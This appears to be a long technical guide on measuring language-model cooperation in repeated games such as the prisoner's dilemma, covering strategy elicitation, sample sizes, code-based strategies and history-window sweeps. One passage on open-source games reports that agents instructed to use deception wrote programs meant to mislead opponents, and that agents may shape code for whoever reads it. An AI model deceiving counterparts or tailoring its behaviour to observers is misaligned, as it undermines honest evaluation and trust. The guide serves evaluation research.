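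The game must also have no known end. Against tit-for-tat in a game of exactly ten rounds, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which scores 32 points. A memory-1 player that doesn't know the round number can't reliably do this. X's strategy has to stay fixed as well. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns about its partner is using information from before the previous round, even if it looks like a memory-1 player for long stretches.

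A substitute strategy can also match the original's payoffs without matching its behaviour. In the coin-toss example, tit-for-two-tats always forgives an isolated defection, while its substitute sometimes punishes one. An evaluator can use either to predict the agent's score against a fixed memory-1 partner, but the substitute doesn't show how the agent treats a first defection. A one-round test can misread an agent with a longer memory in the same way.

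Finally, memory can affect which strategies become common, even if cooperation is possible in equilibrium at every memory length. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who all defected at first and tended to copy more successful strategies. New strategies appeared at random, and the researchers varied how many of a partner's past actions a strategy could use, from one to three. Longer memory led to more cooperation when strategies could respond to the order of those actions, but made almost no difference when they could only count them. An evaluator who selects or trains agents over many generations may therefore get less cooperation by showing them only totals of past actions than by listing the same actions in order.

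## Measuring a strategy one situation at a time

When an observation rule leaves only a handful of possible situations, an evaluator can ask an agent what it would do in each one. This is called strategy elicitation. The evaluator writes a separate prompt for every situation, including those that would rarely come up in a game, and asks for one action in each.

### One prompt per situation

Pal and colleagues used a prompt that describes an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds. It calls the two actions L and R and lists the points for each combination, without mentioning cooperation, defection or the prisoner's dilemma. One version covers the opening round, and four others give both players' choices and points from the previous round, one for each possible outcome. The instructions are to reply with a single character and no explanation.

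Each model answered each version 50 times in separate calls. The share of L answers is the model's estimated probability of cooperating in that situation, and the five shares make up a memory-1 strategy. The table shows how many times each model cooperated, with the model's own action listed first in each outcome.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest named strategy |
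|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, so a test limited to that situation would have found almost no difference between them. They differed most after exploiting a partner. Claude and Llama nearly always went back to cooperating, Gemini and GPT-4o almost never did, and GPT-5 did about half the time.

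Tests of this kind often use neutral action labels. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls the actions blue and yellow. Such labels stop a model from reacting to the word "defect", although it may still recognise the game from its payoffs.

In the prompts by Pal and colleagues, L always meant cooperation and always came first, so a model that favoured L would have looked cooperative. A version of the prompt for a single round, with no later interaction, provides a partial check. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in that version, so a bias towards the letter can't explain their cooperation in the repeated game. Llama chose L all 50 times. It switched to R in 37 of 50 trials after being exploited, so it wasn't choosing L regardless of the situation, but the label may have influenced its opening move. Swapping the labels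 in half of the calls would show whether it did.

### Partners and rivals

An evaluator who knows the whole strategy can calculate how it would do against opponents it has not played. Pal and colleagues sorted the strategies into two classes from evolutionary game theory, partners and rivals. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that cooperates fully with a copy of itself. A rival never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does.

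Always defect is a rival but not a partner, since two copies of it earn only 1 point each per round. Always cooperate is neither, because any defector can exploit it. GRIM is both in an endless game, because a defector can gain on it only once, and one round doesn't change the average over infinitely many. If the game might end, that one round affects the average, so GRIM is only a partner. Most memory-1 strategies belong to neither class.

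Pal and colleagues tested for equilibrium by comparing each strategy with every deterministic strategy of the same memory length, which is enough to find any better response.

All five measured strategies were partners in the endless game, including Gemini's, which defected in 9 of its 50 opening moves. Those opening defections make no difference over an endless game, because two copies of Gemini's strategy eventually reach mutual cooperation and never leave it. They escape from mutual defection whenever both happen to cooperate at once, which has a probability of about 0.18 per round.

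At δ = 0.99, only the GPT-4o and Llama strategies were still equilibria. Claude's Forgiver strategy narrowly missed, as the earlier calculation showed. Out of a million random memory-1 opponents, about 2% earned more against Claude's strategy than a copy of it did, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5's strategy and below 0.01% for Gemini's. An evaluator should report these percentages alongside whether each strategy is an equilibrium, because a strategy that narrowly misses may be very hard to exploit.

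### What a second visible round changed

Pal and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the last two rounds visible, which takes 21 prompts. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced partner strategies, while Gemini's and Llama's strategies were neither equilibria nor rival strategies.

The paper's main text lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited, but then describes it as cooperating unless its partner has exploited it twice in a row. The supplementary data support the second description. The table shows how many times in 50 trials each model cooperated when its partner had exploited it in the last round.

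| Model | One round visible | CC two rounds ago | CD two rounds ago | DC two rounds ago | DD two rounds ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 13 | 38 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Llama's leniency makes it exploitable. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, and would average about 3.7 points per round against the two-round strategy. Against the one-round strategy, the same partner would average about 2.9, slightly less than it would by always cooperating.

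Gemini has the opposite problem. With two rounds visible, it never cooperated after two rounds of mutual defection, so two copies can no longer recover from a bad start. Gemini opened with cooperation in 45 of 50 trials, so two copies would both do so about 81% of the time and would otherwise almost always end up defecting forever. Each copy would therefore average about 2.6 points. A partner that always opened with cooperation would average about 2.8 against Gemini, so Gemini's strategy is not a best response to itself.

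Claude defected after mutual cooperation when its partner had exploited it in the round before that, which looks like a long-held grudge. No ordinary game would reveal this response, because Claude always defected immediately after being exploited and so would never reach this situation through its own choices.

Another change in Claude's strategy would matter more in play. With two rounds visible, if the partner exploited Claude and kept defecting, Claude defected for two rounds before cooperating again. A partner that always defects would earn 5, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, averaging 2.33 points per round, compared with 3 against the strategy Claude used with one round visible. Claude also always cooperated after exploiting its partner when it could see one round, but with two it did so only if the partner had exploited it first.

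The equilibrium tests differed slightly. With one visible round the game was endless, while with two it had a one in ten billion chance of ending after each round. This difference is far too small to explain the Gemini and Llama results, where a better response gains at least 0.2 points per round.

Some of the changes may come from the wording. In the two-round test, the prompts for the second round of a game gave the same outcome information as the one-round prompts but also made clear that only one round had been played. Some results differed greatly from those of the original experiment. After mutual defection, Gemini's cooperation fell from 21 trials to 4, while Llama's rose from 28 to 50. Pal and colleagues nevertheless describe the results for the first two rounds as coinciding with the original experiment.

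### Stopping probabilities, goals and known endings

The original prompts mentioned only "several rounds". Pal and colleagues also tested a version with a line giving the probability that the game would end after each round, with values equivalent to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Since a lower δ makes cooperation harder to sustain, agents should become less forgiving as it falls.

Llama became less forgiving once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. At δ = 0.99 it switched from generous tit-for-tat to GRIM, and it played GRIM or something very close to it at every lower value. GPT-4o became more forgiving. It had never cooperated after mutual defection, but with a stopping probability in the prompt it did so in between 13 and 41 of 50 trials. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree.

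After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 cooperated more often at δ = 0.99 than in the original test (43 trials against 27), and much less often at δ = 0.5 (9 trials). Gemini was less likely to open with cooperation as δ fell. Claude played Forgiver throughout, even at δ = 0.5, where a partner that always defects against it earns 3.67 points per round.

Adding a sentence about goals to the prompt had a larger effect. With "Maximize your own number of points" included, Claude defected in every trial, and Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only occasionally, after mutual cooperation. Llama played GRIM, and GPT-5 still cooperated in every opening round and after mutual cooperation. The original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points, so the sentence added little information about the game. Evaluators who use such an instruction should treat the result as the model's strategy under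 that instruction, not as its default.

Pal and colleagues ran one ten-round game for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model against itself. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When the end was known, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in that round but never in the single-round version, which has the same incentives, so they apparently did not treat a known last round as a one-off game.

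### How many calls are enough

The call counts given earlier (250 with one visible round, 1,050 with two and 4,250 with three) assume 50 calls per situation. Whether 50 is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited (26%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). If the true rate is above about a third, an alternating partner does better than a steady cooperator, and Llama's one-round strategy is not an equilibrium. The observed rate is below that threshold, so the best estimate is that the strategy is an equilibrium, but the data can't establish this because the confidence interval includes the threshold.

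Unanimous answers also leave uncertainty. If an agent never takes an action in 50 calls, its true rate of taking that action could still be about 7%. Claude never cooperated after being exploited, but if it actually did so 7% of the time, a partner that always defected would average 3.07 points in the endless game, and Claude's strategy would not be an equilibrium. Any rate above zero would have this effect, so an evaluator cannot prove with any number of calls that the strategy is exactly an equilibrium, and can only put an upper limit on how much a partner could gain.

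Small errors can also accumulate. GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after either player had defected. If its true defection rate after mutual cooperation were 7%, two copies would cooperate for an average of about seven rounds before defecting forever. Their long-run average would be 1 point instead of 3, and the strategy would no longer be a partner.

An evaluator needs about 380 calls per situation to bring the upper limit on the rate of an action that never occurs in the sample down to 1%. The same number gives a margin of about five percentage points for an agent that cooperates half the time. Across all situations, the total is 1,900 calls with one visible round, 7,980 with two and 32,300 with three. It makes sense to start with 50 calls per situation and add more only where a more precise estimate could change the conclusion. With two visible rounds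 there are 21 situations, so about one of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true value by chance.

These calculations assume that the calls are independent. Pal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, to 0 for every model except GPT-5. Fifty identical answers at that setting may be closer to one observation than to 50 separate ones, and the model's answers might vary more at its usual setting. It would be better to use some of the calls to test reworded prompts than to keep repeating the same ones.

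### What the prompt leaves open

The elicitation prompt includes what both players chose and earned, but not whether the partner receives the same information or remembers earlier rounds. It also leaves out the fact that the agent will see only one or two rounds.

The value of cooperating depends on how the partner can respond. An agent that has just exploited its partner has good reason to make amends if the partner saw what happened and might forgive it. If the partner can't see the agent's actions, the agent has no strategic reason to cooperate. GPT-5's 27 out of 50 after exploiting its partner could reflect uncertainty about what the partner could see, or a real tendency to randomise. The equilibrium test doesn't depend on what the agent believed, but any explanation of why it chose an action does.

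The agent also has to accept a history it did not create. In the two-round test, Claude had to respond to situations its own strategy would never produce. A person told "you chose L" may infer something about their own plan, and a language model could do the same. Its answer would then partly depend on what kind of player it infers it is from the invented history.

Finally, the instruction to reply with one character affects models differently. GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting and could work through the problem before answering, while GPT-4o had to choose immediately. A difference between their strategies may therefore come from whether they could reason before answering.

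### Inferring a strategy from played games

Recording real games avoids invented histories. The agent faces the consequences of its own choices, and the evaluator sees behaviour that would actually occur. But the same few situations tend to recur in these games.

The ten-round games between the five models are an extreme example. In the 15 games where the end was unknown, all 300 decisions were cooperative, so these games provide no information about how any model responds to defection. Two copies of Claude's measured two-round strategy playing each other would visit only 3 of the 21 situations. Even opponents chosen to reach as many situations as possible could reach only 15, because Claude's own choices rule out the other 6.

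Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, discusses the same problem for agents trying to learn each other's strategies. Two strategies can be observationally equivalent, meaning they produce the same data, if they differ only after histories that never occur. For example, tit-for-tat and GRIM are equivalent as long as both players cooperate.

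Kang proves that an agent can identify its partner's strategy under three conditions. The true strategy must be on a finite list of candidates, every candidate must give each action at least some small probability, and the wrong candidates' predictions must keep differing from the true one's in the situations that arise. An agent that only wants to respond well may not need the last condition, since it can ignore differences that never affect play, but an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour with a new partner can't ignore them.

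In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the strategies always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Their best version was about 94% accurate on simulated games in which 5% of actions were errors. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models that could see the full history.

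The 94% figure applies only to players that use one of the four strategies. The language models may have used others, and ten rounds of play often matched several of the four at once. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that assigned every matching label. A player that always cooperates with a cooperative partner, for example, could count towards always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The resulting percentages, such as 31.7% always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reflect how often each label matched and are not reliable estimates of how often each model used each strategy. The researchers list both the short games and the restriction to four strategies as weaknesses.

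Scripted opponents help by forcing an agent into new situations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used 13 of them, including one that acts at random and a reverse tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then does the opposite of the agent's last action. This punishes cooperation and rewards defection, so it quickly shows whether an agent will keep exploiting a partner that allows it.

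Some situations remain rare even then. Suppose an agent playing GRIM meets a partner that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. The partner can exploit the agent only once, because the agent defects from then on. A hundred-round game would provide one observation of how the agent responds to being exploited, so collecting 50 would take 50 games, or 50 calls with elicitation.

If the agents can see the full history, the evaluator also can't treat their average response to the last round as a memory-1 strategy. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* estimated how often models cooperated after each of the four outcomes, but as Pal and colleagues point out, those models could see up to 20 earlier rounds. An agent that forgives a first defection and punishes every later one could have the same average as an agent that forgives at random.

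### Writing the strategy as code

An evaluator can also ask the agent to write its whole strategy as a program. Pal and colleagues describe a study by Willis and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies in words, then turned them into Python functions. The researchers prompted the models for aggressive, neutral or cooperative strategies, which then competed in simulated populations. Aggressive strategies were usually at a disadvantage. Noise exposed weaknesses in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies and led to more mutual defection.

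A program specifies what to do in every situation, including those that never arise in play. The evaluator can run it thousands of times without calling the model again. The program can use the full history without making measurement impractical. If it randomises, the evaluator can read the probabilities from the code instead of estimating them.

But writing a program requires the model to plan rather than react. A model that writes a forgiving program might still retaliate when it reads in a prompt that its partner has just defected. The program may also contain mistakes that make it play differently from what the model intended. And one program is only one sample, because the model might write a different one on the next call. To check how well the methods agree, an evaluator could ask for 50 programs, run each in the five one-round situations, and compare the results with the elicited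 strategy.

### Open-source games

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing its actions. This allows a new kind of agreement, in which a program cooperates on the condition that the other program will cooperate too. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand strategic code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on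 programs that randomise.

This is good evidence that models can follow the code, but the question is narrow. The correct answer is the same for always cooperate, tit-for-tat and GRIM, so a model could score perfectly without knowing which programs retaliate. An agent needs to know that to decide whether it can safely defect.

In the main experiment, copies of Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other, then revised them over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their points, some to maximise them without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. The researchers also tracked how much each program used its opponent's code while running.

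Programs relied on inspecting code during play most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, often settling on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still responded to each other, since GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. The agents mostly adapted by changing their programs between stages, rather than by having them inspect code during play.

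Open-source games show how agents behave when their strategies are visible, which is nearly the opposite of testing them under restricted observability. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that perfect transparency may give agents more information than they would have outside an experiment. An agent may also write code partly to influence whoever reads it. The agents told to use deception were the only ones that regularly wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead their opponents. To get a strategy that the agent has not tailored to its readers, an evaluator should keep the code private and tell the agent that it is private.

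## How the length of visible history changes cooperation

Strategy elicitation becomes impractical beyond about three visible rounds. To study longer histories, an evaluator has to have agents play whole games, varying only how many past rounds they can see. *The Memory Curse* is a detailed example of this method, and evaluators can learn as much from its flaws as from its results.

### Setting up the sweep

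The study tested seven open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. All are well behind the strongest current systems. Each model played copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination three times, for 756 games in all.

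The prompt stated that there was a 99% chance of another round and told agents to maximise their long-run total and to reason briefly before choosing. It also stated the window length (for example, "the most recent 80 rounds"), so changing the window changed the instructions as well as the history. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving the number out.

The games seem to have run for the full 500 rounds, although the paper says each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Under that rule, a game would last about 99 rounds on average, and only about 5 of the 756 games (0.7%) would reach round 500. But the paper reports 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 756 × 500, describes some follow-up runs as 500 rounds each, and quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500.

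There is good reason to run games for all 500 rounds, because if they had really ended at random, 55% would have stopped before any agent had 80 past rounds to look at. But a plain average over the 500 rounds gives too much weight to late play, since rounds after the hundredth make up 80% of that average but only about 37% of the play that agents could expect.

The paper also reports payoffs weighted by the chance of reaching each round, which shows how much this matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth 200 points and mutual defection 100, widening the window from 2 to 80 rounds lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff by 75 points unweighted and 58 points weighted. For Gemma in the trust game, weighting reduces the loss from 3.4 points to 2.5. In these two cases, the declines are about a quarter smaller under the stated rule, but still large.

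### What happened as the window grew

The table gives cooperation rates in percent for six of the 28 model-game pairs and the average across all 28.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 50 | 23 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
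| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1 | 0 | 51 | 46 | 45 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout, traveller's dilemma | 35 | 0 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Average of all 28 pairs | 23 | 72 | 77 | 74 | 68 | 62 | 60 | 53 | 50 |

Agents that saw no history mostly defected, and a short window raised cooperation sharply. Cooperation then declined with longer windows in 18 of the 28 pairs. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% with two rounds visible to 20.6% with 80. Across the 18 pairs, the drop between those two window lengths ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of 39.

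The paper classifies the other ten pairs as immune because they stayed at 95% or more. That is true only with two or more visible rounds, and even then one of the ten, Qwen in the trust game, dropped to 90.2% at ten rounds before recovering.

The effect of window length depended heavily on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round at every window length from one to 80. An evaluator who tested one of those five models on only this game would have concluded that window length made no difference.

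The cooperation rate can also exaggerate a change. In the traveller's dilemma, only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperation, and two agents who both make the lowest claim receive 2 points each. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate with one round visible was 0.4%, yet its agents averaged 4.00 points because they almost always both claimed 4. Between two and 80 visible rounds, Qwen's rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. GPT-OSS-20B's payoff fell from 3.53 to 2.17, which is much closer to a real collapse. Reporting payoffs beside cooperation rates helps readers distinguish a small drop in claims from a collapse.

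The researchers attribute this to long windows keeping old defections, and the retaliation that followed, in view. With a two-round window, two agents no longer see any defections once they have cooperated twice in a row, whereas with an 80-round window they must cooperate for 80 rounds in a row. Four further experiments tested parts of this explanation.

### Replacing the history with cooperative records

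A longer window makes the prompt longer, so models might cooperate less just because they handle long prompts badly. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | Last 40 real | Last 10 real | Last 2 real | Ordinary two-round window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
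| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 11 | 46 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 26 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 32 | 66 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 12 | 71 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 29 | 33 | 45 | 38 |

Prompt length alone can't explain the low cooperation at 80 rounds, because cooperation rose by more than 70 points for three of the five models without any change in length.

The invented records remove old defections, but they also show each agent that its partner has cooperated 78 times. All five models cooperated more when given these records than when given an ordinary two-round window. The experiment shows that agents respond to what the history contains, but it can't separate the harm done by old defections from the benefit of a long cooperative record. Filling the space with irrelevant text would be a better test of length, because the agents would then know only about the two real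 rounds.

A variation in the traveller's dilemma comes closer to testing the effect of bad records. The researchers filled the history with a mixture of mutual highest and mutual lowest claims, roughly in proportion to the claims the agents had actually made. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after purely cooperative records and 3% after the mixture. Mistral cooperated 52% of the time after the cooperative records and 29% after the mixture, while the two Llama models almost always cooperated in both cases.

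### Giving the two agents different windows

When both agents see the same number of past rounds, a small change in how each responds can grow into a large change in cooperation. One agent defects slightly more, its partner reacts, and both then see a worse record. Pairing an agent that sees two rounds with one that sees 80 helps separate an agent's own response from this feedback, because both are in the same game.

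In the trust game, the agent with the long window cooperated less than the other agent in all five models tested. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated 4% of the time and the other agent 32%. With Mistral, the rates were 31% and 41%. This difference between the agents rules out that the long window merely coincided with games that went badly for both sides.

For every model except Mistral, the gap between the two agents in the mixed pair was 42% to 67% as large as the gap between a pair of short-window agents and a pair of long-window agents. Feedback probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A sweep in which each model plays itself therefore measures how a pair behaves, and may overstate how much the window changes one agent's response to a given partner.

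Player 1 always had the short window, and according to the paper, the trust game's payoffs depend on role. Some of the gap could therefore come from the role, which an evaluator could check by swapping the windows. Results were mixed in the public goods game, which has no such roles. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short window contributed 38% of the time, compared with 5% for its two long-window partners, but for Llama 4 Scout the difference was less than one percentage point.

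The paper also concludes that a single long-window agent spreads distrust through a group, but groups of Llama 4 Scout agents showed the opposite pattern. They contributed 83% of the time when all three agents had short windows and about 90% when one or two had long ones.

### Removing the written reasoning

In another version, agents had to give their action without any explanation, which in some cases eliminated the decline. At 80 rounds, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 7% of trust-game decisions when it reasoned in writing and in 100% when it did not.

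That is the largest difference at 80 rounds, and the paper's summary of this experiment covers each model's most affected game. The average effect across all 28 pairs is smaller, with cooperation falling by 27 points with written reasoning and 15 points without it between two and 80 visible rounds. But GPT-OSS-20B fell from 97% to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 2% in the trust game.

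Written reasoning therefore makes the decline worse on average, but the decline can occur without it. The two GPT-OSS models are weaker evidence on this point because they are reasoning models and may have worked through the problem before giving their one-line answer.

The results without reasoning also contain an anomaly at three rounds. Gemma contributed nothing to the public pot at any window except three, where it contributed 79% of the time. Llama 3.3 cooperated in every trust-game decision at every window from one to 80 except three, where it cooperated 61% of the time. Both figures are close to the results with reasoning (71% and 51%), and several other models show the same pattern. The three-round runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. The anomaly is noticeable only because the sweep included neighbouring windows.

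### Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning

The agents' explanations changed along with their behaviour. Words such as "trust" and "mutual" were rarer with 80 rounds of visible history than with two, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while "risk", "betray" and similar words were about as common. Pairs classed as immune also used more forward-looking language. These are correlations, and agents stuck in mutual defection would naturally write less about cooperation.

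To test whether reasoning style affects behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected examples that discussed the long term, regardless of the action chosen. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose after fine-tuning from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

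Because 98% of the examples selected for forward-looking language ended in cooperation, the model could have learned either to think ahead or simply to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and trust game, it could even have learned to answer "A0", the label for cooperation in both games and in the training data.

Only the traveller's dilemma really tests transfer to a new label, because there A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is the cooperative one. The improvement in that game rules out simple copying of the label, although at some window lengths 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into low claims. The improvement could still come from a general habit of cooperating. An evaluator could test for such a habit by training a second model on equally forward-looking examples, half of which end in defection, or by pairing the tuned model with a partner that always defects.

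Ordinary training may instead make models cooperate less when they see more history. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 versions of seven model families at different stages of training, using history windows of two and 40 rounds. Averaged over six games, the longer window lowered cooperation by about 1 point in models that had only been pretrained, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. These games also had a stated 99% chance of continuing, but the agents did not know that they ran for a fixed 200 rounds.

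In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models saved records from earlier public goods games and asked for a single contribution decision, which removed the feedback between players. Showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 points after further training. The drops were 16 and 12 points, respectively, when the researchers told the models that this was the last round and that past behaviour no longer had any strategic use. But hiding the records also shortened the prompt, so this test, unlike the one with invented histories, can't separate the effect of the records from the effect of prompt length.

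### Why other studies found little effect

A study that compares only windows of two to four rounds can easily miss a steep decline in cooperation that appears by 80 rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, average cooperation across the 28 pairs fell by only 3 points when the window grew from two rounds to three, but by 27 points when it grew from two to 80. For GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, cooperation rose from 93% at two rounds to 99% at three and five, so an evaluator who tested only those windows would have concluded that more history increases cooperation.

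The effect of window length also depends on the partner. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) varied the window of visible history in 100-round games against a partner that always defected. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at the same rate whatever the window. But because the partner never changed its behavior, a longer window gave the agents almost nothing new to react to. The partner also couldn't react to the agents' moves, which ruled out any feedback between them.

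Llama 2 did change in that experiment, but in the opposite direction. Its partner always defected. With ten rounds visible, Llama 2 learned to defect and kept defecting, but with the full history it drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds, which is a mistake against such a partner. More cooperation with a longer window can therefore mean that a model has stopped using the history.

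Earlier studies often used games too short to test long windows. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had agents play ten-round games and showed them all previous rounds. When a partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, unless the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. This resembles the grudge-holding that might make long histories harmful, but the design can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of approaching the known end of the game, because both changed together with each round.

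Short windows can still have large effects. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. As the window grew from zero to three past interactions with each neighbour, cooperation fell from 90% to 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and rose from 28% to 77% for Gemma 3 4B. Even with a window of zero, agents could see what their neighbours were currently playing, so they had more information than players with an empty history would have in a two-player game.

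Outside simple games, the direction of the effect also varies between models. In a coding task in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), full history raised the rate at which Gemini agents did each other favours from 71% to 87.5%, lowered it slightly for GPT and barely changed it for DeepSeek. An evaluator can't assume that an effect found in one model will go in the same direction in another.

### Choosing the windows

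A sweep should include a window of zero as a control and one or two short windows, then roughly double the length at each step up to at least the longest history that matters for the evaluation. Small steps are unnecessary among long windows, where one more round adds little. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used windows of 2, 5 and 10 for a game in which agents try to agree on a name. In the average of the 28 pairs, that range would have captured only about half of the decline between windows of 2 and 80.

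Testing only the shortest and longest windows is risky as well, because cooperation can peak in between. The games also need to be much longer than the longest window. Agents with 40-round and 80-round windows see the same history until round 42, so a 50-round game could hardly distinguish them.

Three runs per window are too few to give a reliable average. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the traveller's dilemma averaged 34% with a 40-round window, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Roughly, one run cooperated throughout and the other two collapsed, so the average doesn't describe any of them. GPT-OSS-20B's contribution rate in the public goods game with an 80-round window was 5% in the main sweep but 21% where the same condition appears again alongside the unequal windows.

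The 500 rounds within a run don't solve this problem, because each round depends on the ones before it. If every run ends in either cooperation or collapse, even 30 runs leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points on the share that end in cooperation. Thirty 200-round runs at each of five windows would take 60,000 calls for one model in a two-player game, compared with 27,000 for the original design of three 500-round runs at each of nine windows. For most purposes, the extra runs are more useful than the extra windows and rounds.

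Testing with a single window can't show how the length of visible history affects cooperation, because measuring that effect requires comparing windows. It can also give the wrong ranking of models. With two rounds visible in the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 93% of the time and Mistral-7B 38%. With 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 7% of the time and Mistral-7B 35%.

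## Testing a result for distortion before reporting it

To find out whether a result comes from the agent or from the observation rule, an evaluator has to change one feature of the test at a time and rerun it. If the result stays the same, it is reasonable to attribute it to the agent. If it changes, the original result may still be correct, but only for that agent under that rule. For example, if two models swap ranks when the evaluator widens the observation window, at least part of the original ranking came from the observation rule.

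The table lists five ways a result can mislead, starting with those that take the least work to check.

| Possible problem | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy with a longer memory looks like a simpler one | The measured probabilities change with the opponent | Vary the opponents, including some outside the reduced set |
| The agent reads something into the short view | Behaviour changes when the prompt explains the view | Explain the rule in some runs and compare |
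| The agent recognises a textbook game | New labels change its play, or new payoffs don't | Change labels and payoffs separately |
| The agent has the information but doesn't use it | It scores well below what the visible history allows | Compare its score with the best response to that history |
| The result holds only in simple games | Predictions fail in a richer setting | Add realism in stages |

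### Different strategies with the same record

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-two-tats, so it defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. It can see the full history, but the evaluator analyses its play as if it reacted only to the partner's last action. If the partner defects at random in 30% of rounds, about 30% of its defections follow another defection, and the agent retaliates only after those. The agent therefore seems to forgive 70% of defections. Against a partner that defects, also at random, in 80% of rounds, the same agent seems to forgive only 20%.

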